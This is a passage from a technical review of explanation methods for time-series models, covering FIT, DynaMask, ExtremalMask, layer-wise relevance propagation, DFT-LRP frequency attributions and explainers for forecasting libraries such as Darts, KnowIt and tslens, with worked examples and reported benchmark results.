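where $\mu_k$ is the rate without any earlier events, $t^n_i$ is the time of the $i$-th event of type $n$, $\alpha_{kn}$ is how strongly that type raises the rate of type $k$, and $\beta_{kn}$ is how fast the effect fades. Suppose there is one type of event, $\alpha$ is 1 and the effect halves every hour. An event at 1:00 adds 0.5 to the rate at 2:00 and 0.25 to the rate at 3:00. The importance of the event therefore depends on which moment the user asks about, and a single score per event cannot express this.

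The formula describes how the data were generated, but a network trained on the data may have learned something else. A mismatch between the scores and the formula can therefore come from the network rather than the explanation method.

### FIT: which channel explains a change in the prediction

FIT, short for Feature Importance in Time, looks at how the model's predicted probabilities change when the readings of step $t$ arrive. It gives a channel, or a set of channels $S$, credit for the part of the change that its readings can explain without the others:

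$$I(S, t) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid X_{1:t}) \,\|\, p(y \mid X_{1:t-1})\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid X_{1:t}) \,\|\, p(y \mid X_{1:t-1}, x_{S,t})\big)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero if they are the same. The first term is the whole change at step $t$, and the second is the part that remains unexplained when only the readings in $S$ are available.

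For example, suppose new readings raise a patient's predicted risk of death from 20% to 80%. The whole change is 0.83. If heart rate alone would have raised the risk to 70%, the unexplained part is 0.03 and heart rate scores 0.81. If temperature alone would have left the risk at 20%, it scores 0. If blood pressure alone would have lowered the risk to 10%, it scores −0.53, because it moves the prediction away from its final value. A fall in risk can also produce a positive score, so the sign doesn't show whether a reading raised or lowered the risk.

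A model usually can't run on the heart rate alone, so FIT fills in the other channels. It trains a second network, the generator, to predict each step's readings from the past. Given the patient's history and the new heart rate, the generator draws plausible values for the missing channels. FIT runs the model on many of these draws and averages the predictions. This is more realistic than inserting zeros, but the explanation depends on the generator as well as the model, so a poor generator can make the model appear to behave strangely even when it works well.

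FIT can score several channels together, which helps when a fall in blood pressure is worrying only if the heart rate changes too. With a single channel, no other readings are missing, so the second term is zero and FIT only measures how far the prediction moved at each step. The user can get this directly from the model's outputs.

FIT also scores a reading only by its effect at the moment it arrives. Tonekaboni and colleagues leave delayed effects to later work. Their tests defined importance the same way. In one artificial dataset, a hidden state controlled which of the channels determined the label, and only readings at a change of state counted as important. FIT's average precision was 0.171, against 0.041 for the next best method.

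The group removed each patient's 50 highest-scoring readings from intensive-care records and measured how much worse the models performed. Removing the readings that FIT scored highest caused the largest drop for a model that predicted mortality, but not for one that predicted treatments such as ventilation. The error ranges overlapped in both cases.

### DynaMask: learning which readings to keep

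The methods so far score one step at a time. DynaMask instead looks for a small set of readings that together are enough to reproduce the prediction. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, do this with a mask, a table of numbers between 0 and 1 with one entry for each reading. An entry of 1 keeps the reading, an entry of 0 replaces it with an average of its neighbours in time, and values in between blend the two:

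$$\tilde{x}_{t,i} = m_{t,i}\,x_{t,i} + (1 - m_{t,i})\,\mu_{t,i}, \qquad \mu_{t,i} = \frac{1}{2W+1}\sum_{s=t-W}^{t+W} x_{s,i}$$

The window size $W$ sets how many neighbours the average includes. The paper also offers an average over past values only, which suits forecasting, and a blur that gives more weight to closer neighbours.

DynaMask finds the mask by gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks. The network under study stays fixed and only the mask changes, so as to minimise

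$$L_{\text{error}} + \lambda_a\,\big\|\mathrm{sort}(M) - r_a\big\|^2 + \lambda_c \sum_{t,i} |m_{t+1,i} - m_{t,i}|$$

The first term of DynaMask's loss measures how much the prediction changes when the mask is applied. The second sorts the mask's entries and compares them with $r_a$, a list of zeros followed by ones, which pushes a chosen fraction $a$ of the entries towards 1 and the rest towards 0. An optional third term penalises jumps between neighbouring time steps. The user can also try several values of $a$ and keep the smallest one whose mask reproduces the prediction closely enough. DynaMask alters the input, as ordinary occlusion does, but it also needs derivatives.

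In the three-step example, suppose the window covers the whole series, so the average is 2 at every step. The first reading is already 2, so replacing it changes nothing. The mask $(0, 1, 1)$ therefore reproduces the output of 7, and the first reading counts as unimportant. Integrated Gradients gave it a score of 3 with a zero baseline and 0 with the average as the baseline. The local average is also a baseline, so a different window could give a different mask.

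DynaMask can also miss a channel that matters because its readings stay the same. If a patient's blood pressure is dangerously low for 48 hours, the average of each reading's neighbours is just as low. DynaMask can replace every reading with that average without changing the prediction, so the mask may leave out blood pressure even when it led the model to predict death.

### ExtremalMask: learning the replacement too

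Averages are also poor replacement values in a series with a regular pattern. Suppose a signal has a spike every second and the model detects only unusually large spikes. Averaging flattens an ordinary spike, and the model's output may change because the spike is missing, in which case the method marks that spike as important. Another ordinary spike would be a better replacement, but the nearest one may be too far away to be included in a local average.

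Enguehard (2023), in *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions*, therefore trains a small network, $\mathrm{NN}$, to produce the replacement along with the mask. The altered series is

$$\tilde{x} = m \odot x + (1 - m) \odot \mathrm{NN}(x)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the tables entry by entry. The method, called ExtremalMask, minimises

$$\lambda_1 \|m\|_1 + \lambda_2 \|\mathrm{NN}(x)\|_1 + L_{\text{error}}$$

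where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute values. The first term keeps the mask small. Without the second, the small network could simply copy the original series. The prediction would then stay the same with every reading masked, and nothing would seem important. The second term prevents this by pulling the replacement towards zero.

This remedy works against the method's aim because a regular spike is far from zero. The penalty allows a spike only if it helps to preserve the prediction. *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations* (2024) makes the related criticism that learned replacements may not resemble real data, and proposes a competing method that pulls them towards real examples with a different outcome.

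The results depend heavily on the balance between the terms. In Enguehard's test on artificial data, precision was 0.89 and recall 0.75 with both weights at 1. With $\lambda_1$ at 10, they fell to 0.30 and 0.16. Users can't measure precision and recall this way on real data, where the right answer is unknown.

### What the two mask papers found

The 2021 and 2023 results are best treated as historical, because newer methods have followed and the numbers changed between the two papers. Both papers report precision and recall, each averaged over all cut-offs between 0 and 1 for counting a reading as highlighted.

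Crabbé and van der Schaar first tested DynaMask on tables of 50 time steps by 50 channels, using the sum of the squares of a few chosen readings in place of a trained model's output. All methods had a precision of at least 0.99. When only a few channels mattered, DynaMask had a recall of 0.58, and the other methods had recalls of 0.14 to 0.16.

The large gap comes mainly from how the measure works. With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients scores each informative reading as exactly its square and every other reading as zero, which matches the formula perfectly. If two informative readings are 3 and 1, their scores are 9 and 1, or 1 and 0.11 after rescaling. The second score passes few of the cut-offs, which lowers the recall. DynaMask pushes its scores towards 0 or 1, so it does better on this measure even though it reveals less about how much each reading contributed.

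The second test used artificial series of 200 steps and three channels. A hidden state switched between the second and third channels as the one that determined the label. Enguehard repeated this test for ExtremalMask and got very different figures for some of the same methods:

| Method | Precision, 2021 | Recall, 2021 | Precision, 2023 | Recall, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynaMask | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
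| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| LIME | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| FIT | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| ExtremalMask | – | – | 0.89 | 0.78 |

Integrated Gradients seemed to mark 87% of all readings in 2021, when only a third mattered, but in 2023 it was among the most precise methods. Enguehard attributes such differences to "a few issues" in the original DynaMask code. Someone who read only the 2021 paper would have drawn the wrong conclusion about this standard method because of a software error.

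FIT did poorly in both papers, although it had performed best on very similar data in 2020. The main reason is probably that the papers define the right answer differently. Tonekaboni and colleagues counted only readings at a change of state as important, whereas the mask papers count one reading at every step. Each definition favours its inventors' own method, though neither is wrong.

Both papers also used MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. Enguehard trained a network to predict death in hospital from 48 hours of data, then replaced the 20% of readings with the highest scores and measured how far the predictions moved. A larger number in this table means a larger change, which suggests that the method had found readings that matter:

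| Replacement used to fit the mask | Test refills with patient's average | Test refills with zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Local average (DynaMask) | 0.097 | 0.106 |
| Zeros | 0.116 | 0.305 |
| Learned from past and future (ExtremalMask) | 0.118 | 0.318 |
| Learned from the past only (ExtremalMask) | 0.122 | 0.344 |

Enguehard concludes that learned replacements are better than fixed ones. The table supports a weaker claim, because replacing values with zeros achieves most of the improvement over DynaMask without any learning of replacements. The data were normalised, so a zero is the average over all patients. Enguehard suggests that many measurements hardly change during a stay, so a patient's own average reveals much of what the mask is supposed to hide, as with the constantly low blood pressure.

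Learning from the past alone worked slightly better than also using the future, which surprised Enguehard. The explanations also showed that the network relied mostly on the latest readings. Enguehard confirmed this independently of the scores by masking readings. When the last 12 hours were masked, the network no longer predicted death for any of the patients it had flagged, while masking early hours made little difference.

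A more recent comparison, *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (2025), recommends both mask methods for explaining predictions of organ failure. For two example patients, the mask methods' scores varied less from hour to hour than those of other methods and rose as the failure approached. Smooth scores are easier to read, but DynaMask penalizes jumps, so its scores can be smooth regardless of how the model behaves.

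### Datasets and limits

time_interpret comes with five datasets, so users can test a method before they trust it on their own data:

| Dataset | Contents | Right answer available |
|---|---|---|
| Arma | Artificial series and a formula that uses only some of the readings | Yes |
| Hidden Markov model | Three channels, with a hidden state that selects the one that matters | Yes |
| Hawkes | Artificial events that trigger further events | Yes, with two time axes |
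| MIMIC-III | Intensive-care records, for predicting death or blood pressure | No |
| BioBank | British health records, for predicting conditions such as type 2 diabetes | No |

Access to BioBank requires a formal application. None of the datasets combines real recordings with known correct explanations, so good results on the artificial datasets may not hold for hospital data.

The library offers no counterfactuals, so a doctor cannot use it to see what a healthy version of a recording would look like. The mask methods also don't show whether a reading raised or lowered the risk, which Enguehard names as a drawback for healthcare. Integrated Gradients does show this, and a user can run it inside the tunnel.

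Cropping suits models that accept a series of any length. Many ECG classifiers take a fixed ten-second recording and give one diagnosis at the end. For these, the user has to pad the cropped recording, and the tunnel then explains the model's output on a fragment followed by a flat line, a kind of input that may be absent from the training data. Ordinary methods suit these classifiers better because the model uses the whole recording to make its diagnosis, so there are no future values to hide.

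Cropping also takes time because the tunnel runs its method once for every step. Integrated Gradients with 50 points therefore needs 2,400 passes through the network for 48 hourly readings and 50,000 for a recording of 1,000 steps. The mask methods take time because they fit a new mask for every series they explain.

The paper that introduced Time Forward Tunnel and Temporal Integrated Gradients reports no experiments and refers readers to the code for results. The evidence for FIT, DynaMask and ExtremalMask comes mostly from their inventors. Peter and colleagues rate the library's upkeep and documentation highly and date its last update to September 2025. time_interpret's *Attribution Methods* page lists at least one method missing from the 2023 paper, Geodesic Integrated Gradients, so the library has grown since its release.

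## SIGN-XAI-2: explanations by frequency

Heatmaps over time work poorly when the informative pattern is a frequency, as it often is in speech, machine vibration and brain signals. *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that identifies the frequency of a single wave. Every peak and trough carries the same information, so it makes no difference which ones the heatmap marks.

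In their review, Peter and colleagues counted 51 explanation methods in six libraries. Only one of these methods, DFT-LRP, gives scores to frequencies, and only the PyTorch library SIGN-XAI-2 includes it. Three of the review's five authors also worked on SIGN-XAI-2 or on the SIGN method it is named after, so their judgments of the library are not independent. Vielhaben and colleagues in Berlin developed DFT-LRP. It combines a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into waves, with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).

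### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP divides the model's output among the neurons of the last hidden layer, divides each neuron's share among the neurons before it, and continues back to the input. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, require every neuron to pass on exactly as much relevance as it received. The total therefore stays the same in every layer:

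$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_k R_k^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_d R_d^{(1)}$$

Here $R_i^{(l)}$ is the relevance of neuron $i$ in layer $l$, and layer 1 is the input.

This conservation rule does not settle the scores by itself. A method could share out the relevance by the size of each input's contribution and ignore the sign. The shares would add up correctly, but inputs that counted against the prediction would seem to support it. Bach and colleagues therefore define LRP as a set of constraints that several algorithms can satisfy. In the simplest one, neuron $i$ receives this much from neuron $k$ in the next layer:

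$$R_{i\leftarrow k} = \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}\,R_k$$

where $a_i$ is the output of neuron $i$ and $w_{ik}$ is the weight of its connection to $k$. Suppose $k$ has a relevance of 6 and received contributions of 3 and 1. The first input gets three quarters of the relevance, 4.5, and the second gets 1.5. If the contributions were 4 and −3.9, their sum would be only 0.1 and the formula would give 240 and −234. A common variant, LRP-ε, adds a small number to the denominator to prevent such extremes, at the cost of a total that is slightly off. Other variants treat positive and negative contributions differently.

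*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) proves that in networks with ReLU-like activations, the simplest LRP rule gives the same scores as multiplying each input by its derivative, as long as the calculation includes the bias terms (the constants that neurons add to their inputs). LRP differs from this method in its use of other rules for particular layers.

The same rule can still give different scores in different software. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) reports a test on a single neuron with a weight of 1, a bias of −0.25 and an input of 1, so the output is 0.75. Under a rule that passes on only positive contributions, innsight gave the input a relevance of 0.75, while iNNvestigate, a TensorFlow library, gave it 1, which is larger than the output the score is supposed to explain.

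### Zennit: LRP inside PyTorch

*Software for dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann et al., 2026) describes Zennit, a PyTorch library built mainly for LRP. PyTorch computes derivatives by working backwards through the network layer by layer. LRP works backwards in the same way, so Zennit attaches a small function to each layer that replaces the derivative with the relevance. PyTorch then returns the input's LRP score in place of its derivative.

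In Zennit, a composite specifies which rule to use in which layer. The built-in composite `EpsilonGammaBox` uses LRP-ε for fully connected layers, another rule for convolutional layers and a third for the first convolutional layer. That last rule needs the lowest and highest possible input values. Pixels have such limits, but ECG voltages have no obvious ones, so ECG users have to choose them or pick another composite. According to Anders and colleagues, Captum does not support assigning LRP rules by layer type.

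Because LRP lacks implementation invariance, its scores can depend on how a network is built. Zennit reduces this problem with canonizers, which temporarily rewrite the network into a standard form. Batch normalisation layers, for example, rescale the values between other layers, and a canonizer merges each one into a neighbouring layer before LRP runs.

Zennit can attach its functions only to PyTorch modules. SIGN-XAI2's *Getting started* guide therefore warns that every part of the model, including the activation functions, must be a module. Residual networks add a layer's input to its output, often with a plain plus sign, and LRP needs a canonizer for that step. Zennit also contains the version of Integrated Gradients whose scores differed from TSInterpret's on the same ECGs.

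### What SIGN changes

SIGN-XAI-2 adds two methods, SIGN and DFT-LRP, to those it takes from Zennit. Multiplying a derivative by the input gives large readings large scores and a reading of zero no score. SIGN ("Sign-based Improvement of Gradient-based explaNations") multiplies the derivative by the sign of the input instead, so the size of the reading does not scale the score. The documentation presents this as a way to reduce bias in heatmaps.

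Whether the effect of input size is a bias depends on what the user wants to know. For the model $F = 5x_1 + x_2$ with readings of 0.1 and 2, the output is 2.5. Derivative times input gives scores of 0.5 and 2, each equal to the drop in output if that reading alone becomes zero. SIGN gives 5 and 1. These scores reverse the ranking and no longer add up to the output, but they show that the model is more sensitive to the first reading. That could help with an ECG where a missing wave leaves the line near zero, because derivative-times-input scores would also be close to zero there.

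The library can also apply SIGN as the LRP rule for the input layer:

```python
from zennit.attribution import Gradient
from signxai2.composites import EpsilonStdXSIGN

rules = EpsilonStdXSIGN(mu=0, stdfactor=0.3, signstdfactor=0.3)
with Gradient(model=model, composite=rules) as attributor:
    output, relevance = attributor(data, target)
```

`mu` is the threshold between readings that count as negative and those that count as positive. As in Captum, this call doesn't specify which axis is time.

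SIGN-XAI-2's PyPI page lists five kinds of method but not DFT-LRP, although Peter and colleagues ran DFT-LRP from the library.

### How DFT-LRP moves scores from time to frequency

A Fourier transform rewrites a series of $N$ readings as a sum of waves. Each wave has a frequency $k$, the number of full cycles it completes over the series, and $k = 0$ is a constant equal to the series' mean. The reading at step $n$ is then

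$$x_n = \sum_k c_{k,n}, \qquad c_{k,n} = \frac{r_k}{\sqrt{N}}\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi k n}{N} + \varphi_k\Big)$$

where $c_{k,n}$ is what wave $k$ contributes to the reading, $r_k$ is the wave's strength and $\varphi_k$ is its phase, which sets where the peaks fall.

Vielhaben and colleagues obtain scores for the waves in four steps:

1. They put an extra layer in front of the trained model. It takes the waves as input and adds them up into the original readings. This is the inverse Fourier transform, and the model's output does not change, so the model needs no retraining.
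2. They run LRP on the original model, which gives each reading a relevance $R_n$.
3. The extra layer only adds up contributions, so the simplest LRP rule applies. Wave $k$ gets the share $c_{k,n}/x_n$ of the relevance of reading $n$.
4. They add up each wave's shares over time:

$$R_k = \sum_n \frac{c_{k,n}}{x_n}\,R_n$$

The shares of any one reading sum to 1, so the total relevance is the same for the waves as for the readings.

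For example, the series $(3, 2, 1, 2)$ is a constant 2 plus the wave $(1, 0, -1, 0)$. Suppose LRP has given the readings relevances of $(3, 0, 1, 0)$:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution of the constant | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | |
| Contribution of the wave | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | |
| Relevance of the reading | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Relevance passed to the constant | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
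| Relevance passed to the wave | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

At step 1, the constant contributes 2 of the reading's 3 units, so it gets 2 of the 3 units of relevance and the wave gets 1. At step 3, the constant contributes 2 and the wave −1 to a reading of 1, so they get 2 and −1 units of relevance, which add up to that step's relevance of 1. In total, the constant gets all 4 units and the wave gets 0.

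A model that adds the first and third readings would produce these relevances, and its output is 4. Removing the wave changes the series to $(2, 2, 2, 2)$ but leaves the output at 4, so the frequency scores are right. The heatmap over time is highest at the peak and could easily lead a reader to think that the model responds to peaks. If the model instead subtracts the third reading from the first, the relevances are $(3, 0, -1, 0)$, and the same calculation gives 0 to the constant and 2 to the wave.

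The paper's final formula leaves out the factor $1/\sqrt{N}$ and reverses the sign of the phase. Omitting the factor would double the constant's score in this example to 8. Anyone who programs the method from the paper should therefore check that the totals match.

### The trouble with zeros

The division by $x_n$ causes a problem when a reading is zero. Vielhaben and colleagues let such readings pass no relevance to the frequencies, but a reading can be zero because a constant and a wave cancel out. Lowering the example series by 1 gives $(2, 1, 0, 1)$. The model that adds the first and third readings then outputs 2, and removing the wave still has no effect. But only the first reading has any relevance, and DFT-LRP splits it into 1 for the constant and 1 for the wave.

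Multiplying each contribution by the model's derivative, without any division, avoids this error and gives 2 to the constant and 0 to the wave. Zeros are common because programmers often add them to the end of short recordings to make all inputs equally long, as the Berlin group did with its speech data.

SIGN scores don't suit the formula either, so the library's own two methods combine badly. The scores stay large when the reading is small, and dividing by a small reading makes them larger still. In the earlier example, the reading of 0.1 had a SIGN score of 5, and dividing the score by the reading gives 50.

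*Explanation Space* (2024) criticises the extra layer as needlessly complex and wrongly describes it as limited to LRP. The Berlin group also tested the layer with Integrated Gradients and with gradient times input.

### Tests on known frequencies

A second version of DFT-LRP cuts the recording into windows and transforms each one, so the scores show which frequencies mattered and when. This suits speech because its pitch changes over time. But a short window contains few cycles of a wave, which makes similar frequencies hard to tell apart.

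Vielhaben and colleagues measured this effect on artificial series of 2,560 readings, each a mixture of waves and noise. A network had to detect which of four particular frequencies were present, and was right more than 99% of the time. The table shows how much of the positive relevance fell on the right frequencies, where 1 is perfect:

| Scores | Little noise | Strong noise |
|---|---|---|
| DFT-LRP, whole series | 0.94 | 0.80 |
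| DFT-LRP, windows of half the series | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| DFT-LRP, windows of a tenth | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Plain derivatives, whole series | 0.51 | 0.46 |

With the extra layer, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input scored the same as DFT-LRP because the network was almost linear. The test therefore supports assigning relevance to frequencies but gives no reason to prefer LRP over the other two methods.

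LRP did better on a deeper network that recognised spoken digits. The group started from silence and added frequencies in order of relevance, recording how quickly the model's confidence in the right digit rose. LRP scored 0.66, Integrated Gradients 0.60 and gradient times input 0.51.

### Telling women's voices from men's

Peter and colleagues demonstrate DFT-LRP on AudioMNIST, a dataset of spoken digits from 60 speakers. They trained a network to tell female from male voices, using 1,200 recordings of the word "nine", with equal numbers of women and men. It classified all the test recordings correctly. They explained its answer for one woman and one man. When relevance was plotted against time, the scores were scattered across the peaks and troughs of the sound wave. When it was plotted against frequency, the highest scores fell in the usual range of voice pitch for each speaker's sex: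 165 to 255 Hz (cycles per second) for the woman and 90 to 155 Hz for the man.

Two recordings are about 1% of the test set, and the review doesn't report how many others fit the pattern. The pitch ranges are also only the frequencies the model is expected to use. Each wave's score grows with its strength, and the pitch is usually among the strongest frequencies in a voice, so high scores there would be unsurprising even if the model relied partly on something else. For instance, it might have learned to recognise individual speakers. Peter and colleagues don't report whether they kept each speaker's recordings together when they split the data into training and test sets.

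The original paper has better evidence. Vielhaben and colleagues averaged the scores over 3,000 test recordings of all ten digits. For women, the averages were highest at 182 to 255 Hz and at 392 to 487 Hz, roughly twice the pitch. For men, they were highest at 99 to 156 Hz and in two narrow, higher bands. The group also trained a second network directly on the frequencies of the same recordings, which relied mostly on the pitch. The two networks' scores had an average correlation of only 0.43, which suggests that the scores reflect the model and not just the loudness of each frequency.

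### Finding shortcuts

Frequency scores can also reveal that a model has learned the wrong thing. In another experiment, the Berlin group trained a network on recordings of spoken digits after adding low-pitched background noise only to those of "zero". The network learned to rely on the noise and classified 98% of all recordings with added noise as "zero", whatever the speaker said. In the example they show, the heatmap over time hinted at this with some relevance in the silence before and after the word. The frequency scores showed it much more clearly, with the relevance concentrated below 50 Hz, where the noise was.

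The group suspects a similar shortcut in an ECG model that sorted single heartbeats into five types with 95.3% accuracy. For one normal beat, the heatmap over time highlighted the QRS complex, the sharp spike that cardiologists also examine. The explanation by frequency assigned much of the relevance to the constant component, which is the signal's mean. The mean had the highest score in 44.3% of test beats, which the paper calls a majority although it is less than half.

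The group confirmed the shortcut in the added-noise case by testing the network's behaviour, but it relied on the scores alone for the ECG model, so the evidence there is weaker. Padding fills the rest of the 1.5-second window after each beat, so the mean may partly reflect how long the beat lasts, which matters medically. A direct test would be to shift every beat up or down slightly and check whether the diagnoses change.

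### One channel, PyTorch only, and no measure of quality

DFT-LRP handles one channel at a time. A user can run it separately on each of an ECG's 12 leads, but the scores will not show whether a slow wave in one lead mattered only in combination with another lead.

SIGN-XAI-2 also requires PyTorch. *SIGNed explanations*, by Gumpfer, Fischer and Paul, describes an earlier version that also supported TensorFlow, through a modified copy of iNNvestigate. The developers now direct TensorFlow users to a separate, older package. Scores from the two packages may differ, given how iNNvestigate handled the single neuron's bias, so it is useful to compare them on a few examples before switching.

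None of the 52 quality measures in the libraries that Peter and colleagues reviewed was made for frequency explanations. Most measures alter a few inputs and record how the output changes. But each frequency component spans the whole series, so removing one can change nearly every reading and create a signal unlike any in the training data. The Berlin group's test with spoken digits has this weakness. The group warns that such distortions may differ between time and frequency, which makes it hard to measure which of the two explains a model better.

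Newer methods for scoring frequencies exist outside the six libraries. *FREQuency ATTribution* (Mercier, Dengel and Ahmed, 2025) applies occlusion to frequencies instead of time steps. *Time series saliency maps*, a 2026 conference paper, extends Integrated Gradients to frequencies and to other reversible transformations of the signal, and the scores still satisfy completeness. A library for this method works with PyTorch and TensorFlow, according to the EPFL Center for Digital Trust's *Timeseries Saliency Maps* page.

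## KnowIt, tslens and xeries: explaining forecasts

A forecasting model returns a number for every future step of every channel, and each number can have its own explanation, whereas a classifier gives one answer for a whole recording. Suppose a model takes 96 hourly values from each of 7 sensors and forecasts the next 24 hours for all of them. It has 96 × 7 = 672 inputs and 24 × 7 = 168 outputs, so a full explanation of a single forecast contains 672 × 168 = 112,896 attributions.

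Computing all 112,896 scores is often feasible, but they are too many for a person to read. A perturbation-based method that hides each reading once needs 672 runs on altered input, because every run returns all 168 outputs. Gradient-based methods normally need a separate backward pass for each output, so Integrated Gradients with 50 integration points takes 8,400 passes.

### What a shorter explanation hides

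Most tools shrink the table by explaining a single number, such as one future step, the average of the forecast or its peak. Take the series $(2, 1, 3)$ and a model that forecasts two steps, $x_3 + x_1$ and $x_3 - x_1$. With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives these scores:

| Number explained | Value | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First future step | 5 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
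| Second future step | 1 | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| Average | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Peak | 5 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The first reading raises one future step by 2 and lowers the other by 2, so its scores average to 0 and it appears irrelevant. Averaging the absolute scores gives $(2, 0, 3)$, which shows that the first reading matters but not the direction of its effects.

Scores for the height of the peak don't reflect its timing. If an input reading moves the evening peak in electricity demand from 5 p.m. to 8 p.m. without changing its height, the reading scores zero, although a grid operator would want to know about the shift. Explaining one future step avoids both problems but leaves out the rest of the forecast. OmniXAI leaves this choice to the user.

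### Tools inside forecasting packages

Professional forecasters usually work in a forecasting package, and some of these packages now include explanation tools. The SHAP explainer in Darts scores the inputs separately for each future step. The Darts tutorial *Explaining Forecasting Models with SHAP* forecasts the next 24 hours of electricity consumption for homes and small businesses in Zurich. The model's inputs are the past 24 hours of consumption, plus the hour and the day of the week for each of the 24 future hours. Each of these 72 inputs gets a score for each of the 24 forecast hours, which makes 1,728 scores.

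The user can look at one future hour or draw a heatmap of all 24. In the tutorial's heatmap, many past readings have their largest effect exactly 24 hours later, which shows that the model has learned a daily cycle. Averaging over the forecast would hide this pattern. Darts can also explain the upper or lower end of a forecast range, which helps users see what drives the worst case.

According to its older reference page, this Darts explainer worked only with scikit-learn-style models. It now also covers PyTorch networks, including large pre-trained forecasters such as Chronos-2. Darts probably added this after version 0.44.1, since its *Changelog* up to that release in May 2026 does not mention it, so users may need a newer version.

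For PyTorch models, the default is permutation SHAP, which samples random orders of the inputs and, like OmniXAI's explainer, fills hidden inputs with values from reference data. This method suits calendar inputs badly because it treats the 24 future hours as separate inputs, although they always follow one another. Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2026) warn in *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* that a model can then receive a Monday midnight followed by a Friday noon.

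Darts has a second tool, *TFT Explainer for Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFTModel)*, for a single network that calculates the importance of its inputs as part of each forecast. The tool extracts these importance values along with the network's attention. The importance values do not show whether an input raised or lowered the forecast.

NeuralForecast offers five of Captum's methods, with Integrated Gradients as the default. It returns separate scores for past values, for whether each value was available, and for outside information such as a known future trend. In Nixtla's example on airline passengers, the model's baseline prediction is 396.1 and its forecast is 412.8, so the scores account for the difference of 16.7. In the tutorial, the baseline prediction and the scores add up to the forecast within 0.1%. The default baseline input is a series of zeros.

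Nixtla's tutorial says at the start that the tool does not support multivariate models, but it ends with a worked example that scores the effect of each input series on each output series. Testing the installed version would show whether this feature works.

Prior Labs takes a different approach to explaining its own forecasting model in *Interpreting Time-Series Forecasts with TabPFN-TS*. One tool varies a single input, such as the expected supply of wind and solar power, and plots the forecast electricity price, averaged over 24 hours. If solar power lowers prices only around noon, the averaged curve understates that effect and doesn't show when it occurs. Another tool, Window SHAP, scores groups of inputs over several time windows and shows the direction of each effect. A third splits the observed prices into a trend, daily and weekly patterns and a remainder. Its plots describe the data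 rather than explain the forecast, so they would be the same for any model.

### KnowIt: data, network and explanation as separate parts

In most forecasting packages, explanation is an extra. Theunissen, Rabe and Davel (2025), in *KnowIt*, compare nine such packages and find that none has it as a main focus. Their own toolkit, from North-West University in South Africa, covers the whole process from raw data to attributions in three modules:

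- The data module imports a table with timestamps, splits and scales it, and cuts it into windows.
- The trainer module fits a network. The user can pick a built-in design, such as an LSTM or a convolutional network, or supply a new one.
- The interpreter module passes the trained network and the data to Captum and stores the scores.

Because KnowIt's modules are separate, every explanation method works with every network, including newly added ones. KnowIt still offers only three methods: Captum's DeepLIFT, its variant DeepLiftShap, and Integrated Gradients.

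KnowIt specifies the times of a model's inputs and outputs more precisely than Captum does. The user defines a task by delays relative to a prediction point. To forecast the temperature six hours ahead from the last three hours of temperature and wind speed, the input delays run from −2 to 0 and the output delay is 6. An explanation then has six scores, one for each channel at each input time. The delays also show whether a task is a forecast, which requires every input to come before the output.

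The code example in Ecosyste.ms' *knowit* record is not a forecast by that standard, because it estimates one quantity from four others over 33 time steps, the last of which is the moment being estimated. The example then runs DeepLIFT on 100 random points, producing 132 scores for each point.

KnowIt explains one output at a time, so a user with 168 outputs has to choose among them or combine the results. It can select prediction points at random or pick those where the model performs best. Explaining only the best predictions is risky, because a model may rely on different inputs when it fails. The paper's demonstrations are tutorials on importing data, training a network and interpreting it, and they don't test whether the explanations are right.

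### tslens: scores for every future step

tslens comes closest to returning the full table. Islam released it in August 2026 on top of Captum and time_interpret, from which it takes several methods. For 16 series of 96 steps and 7 channels, it returns an array with a separate 96-by-7 map for every output. With 168 outputs, that is about 1.8 million scores. The documentation also explains how to pick out a single future step.

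Its main method is WinTSR, which Islam and Fox (2024), in *WinTSR*, developed from Temporal Saliency Rescaling (TSR):

1. Hide all channels at one time step and measure how much the forecast changes. This is the time score.
2. Hide a single reading at that step and measure the change again.
3. Multiply the two results, after normalising the time scores.

WinTSR needs much less computation than TSR because it measures changes in the forecast itself, not in another method's attribution map. A window of 96 steps and 7 channels takes 96 + 672 = 768 model runs on altered inputs, and fewer if the user skips steps with low time scores. In Islam and Fox's tests on a transformer, WinTSR took 6.3 minutes and TSR took almost 17 hours.

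WinTSR's multiplication can give readings that matter a score of zero. Suppose a model forecasts electricity imports as demand minus local supply, and both were 5 in the last hour. Hiding either one changes the forecast by 5, but hiding both leaves it at 0. The time score is therefore zero, and so is the product for each reading, even though the forecast depends entirely on these two readings. WinTSR also uses absolute changes, so its scores don't show whether a reading raised or lowered the forecast.

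Many recent forecasting networks take several inputs, which makes them harder to explain. Those in TSlib, a widely used collection, take four: past readings, their calendar information, and two more tables for the part of the network that produces the forecast. tslens lets the user pass the first two as a pair and returns an attribution map for each. It holds the other two fixed and does not score them. If a fixed table repeats some past readings, the network can still use values that tslens has hidden elsewhere, and the scores for those values will be too low.

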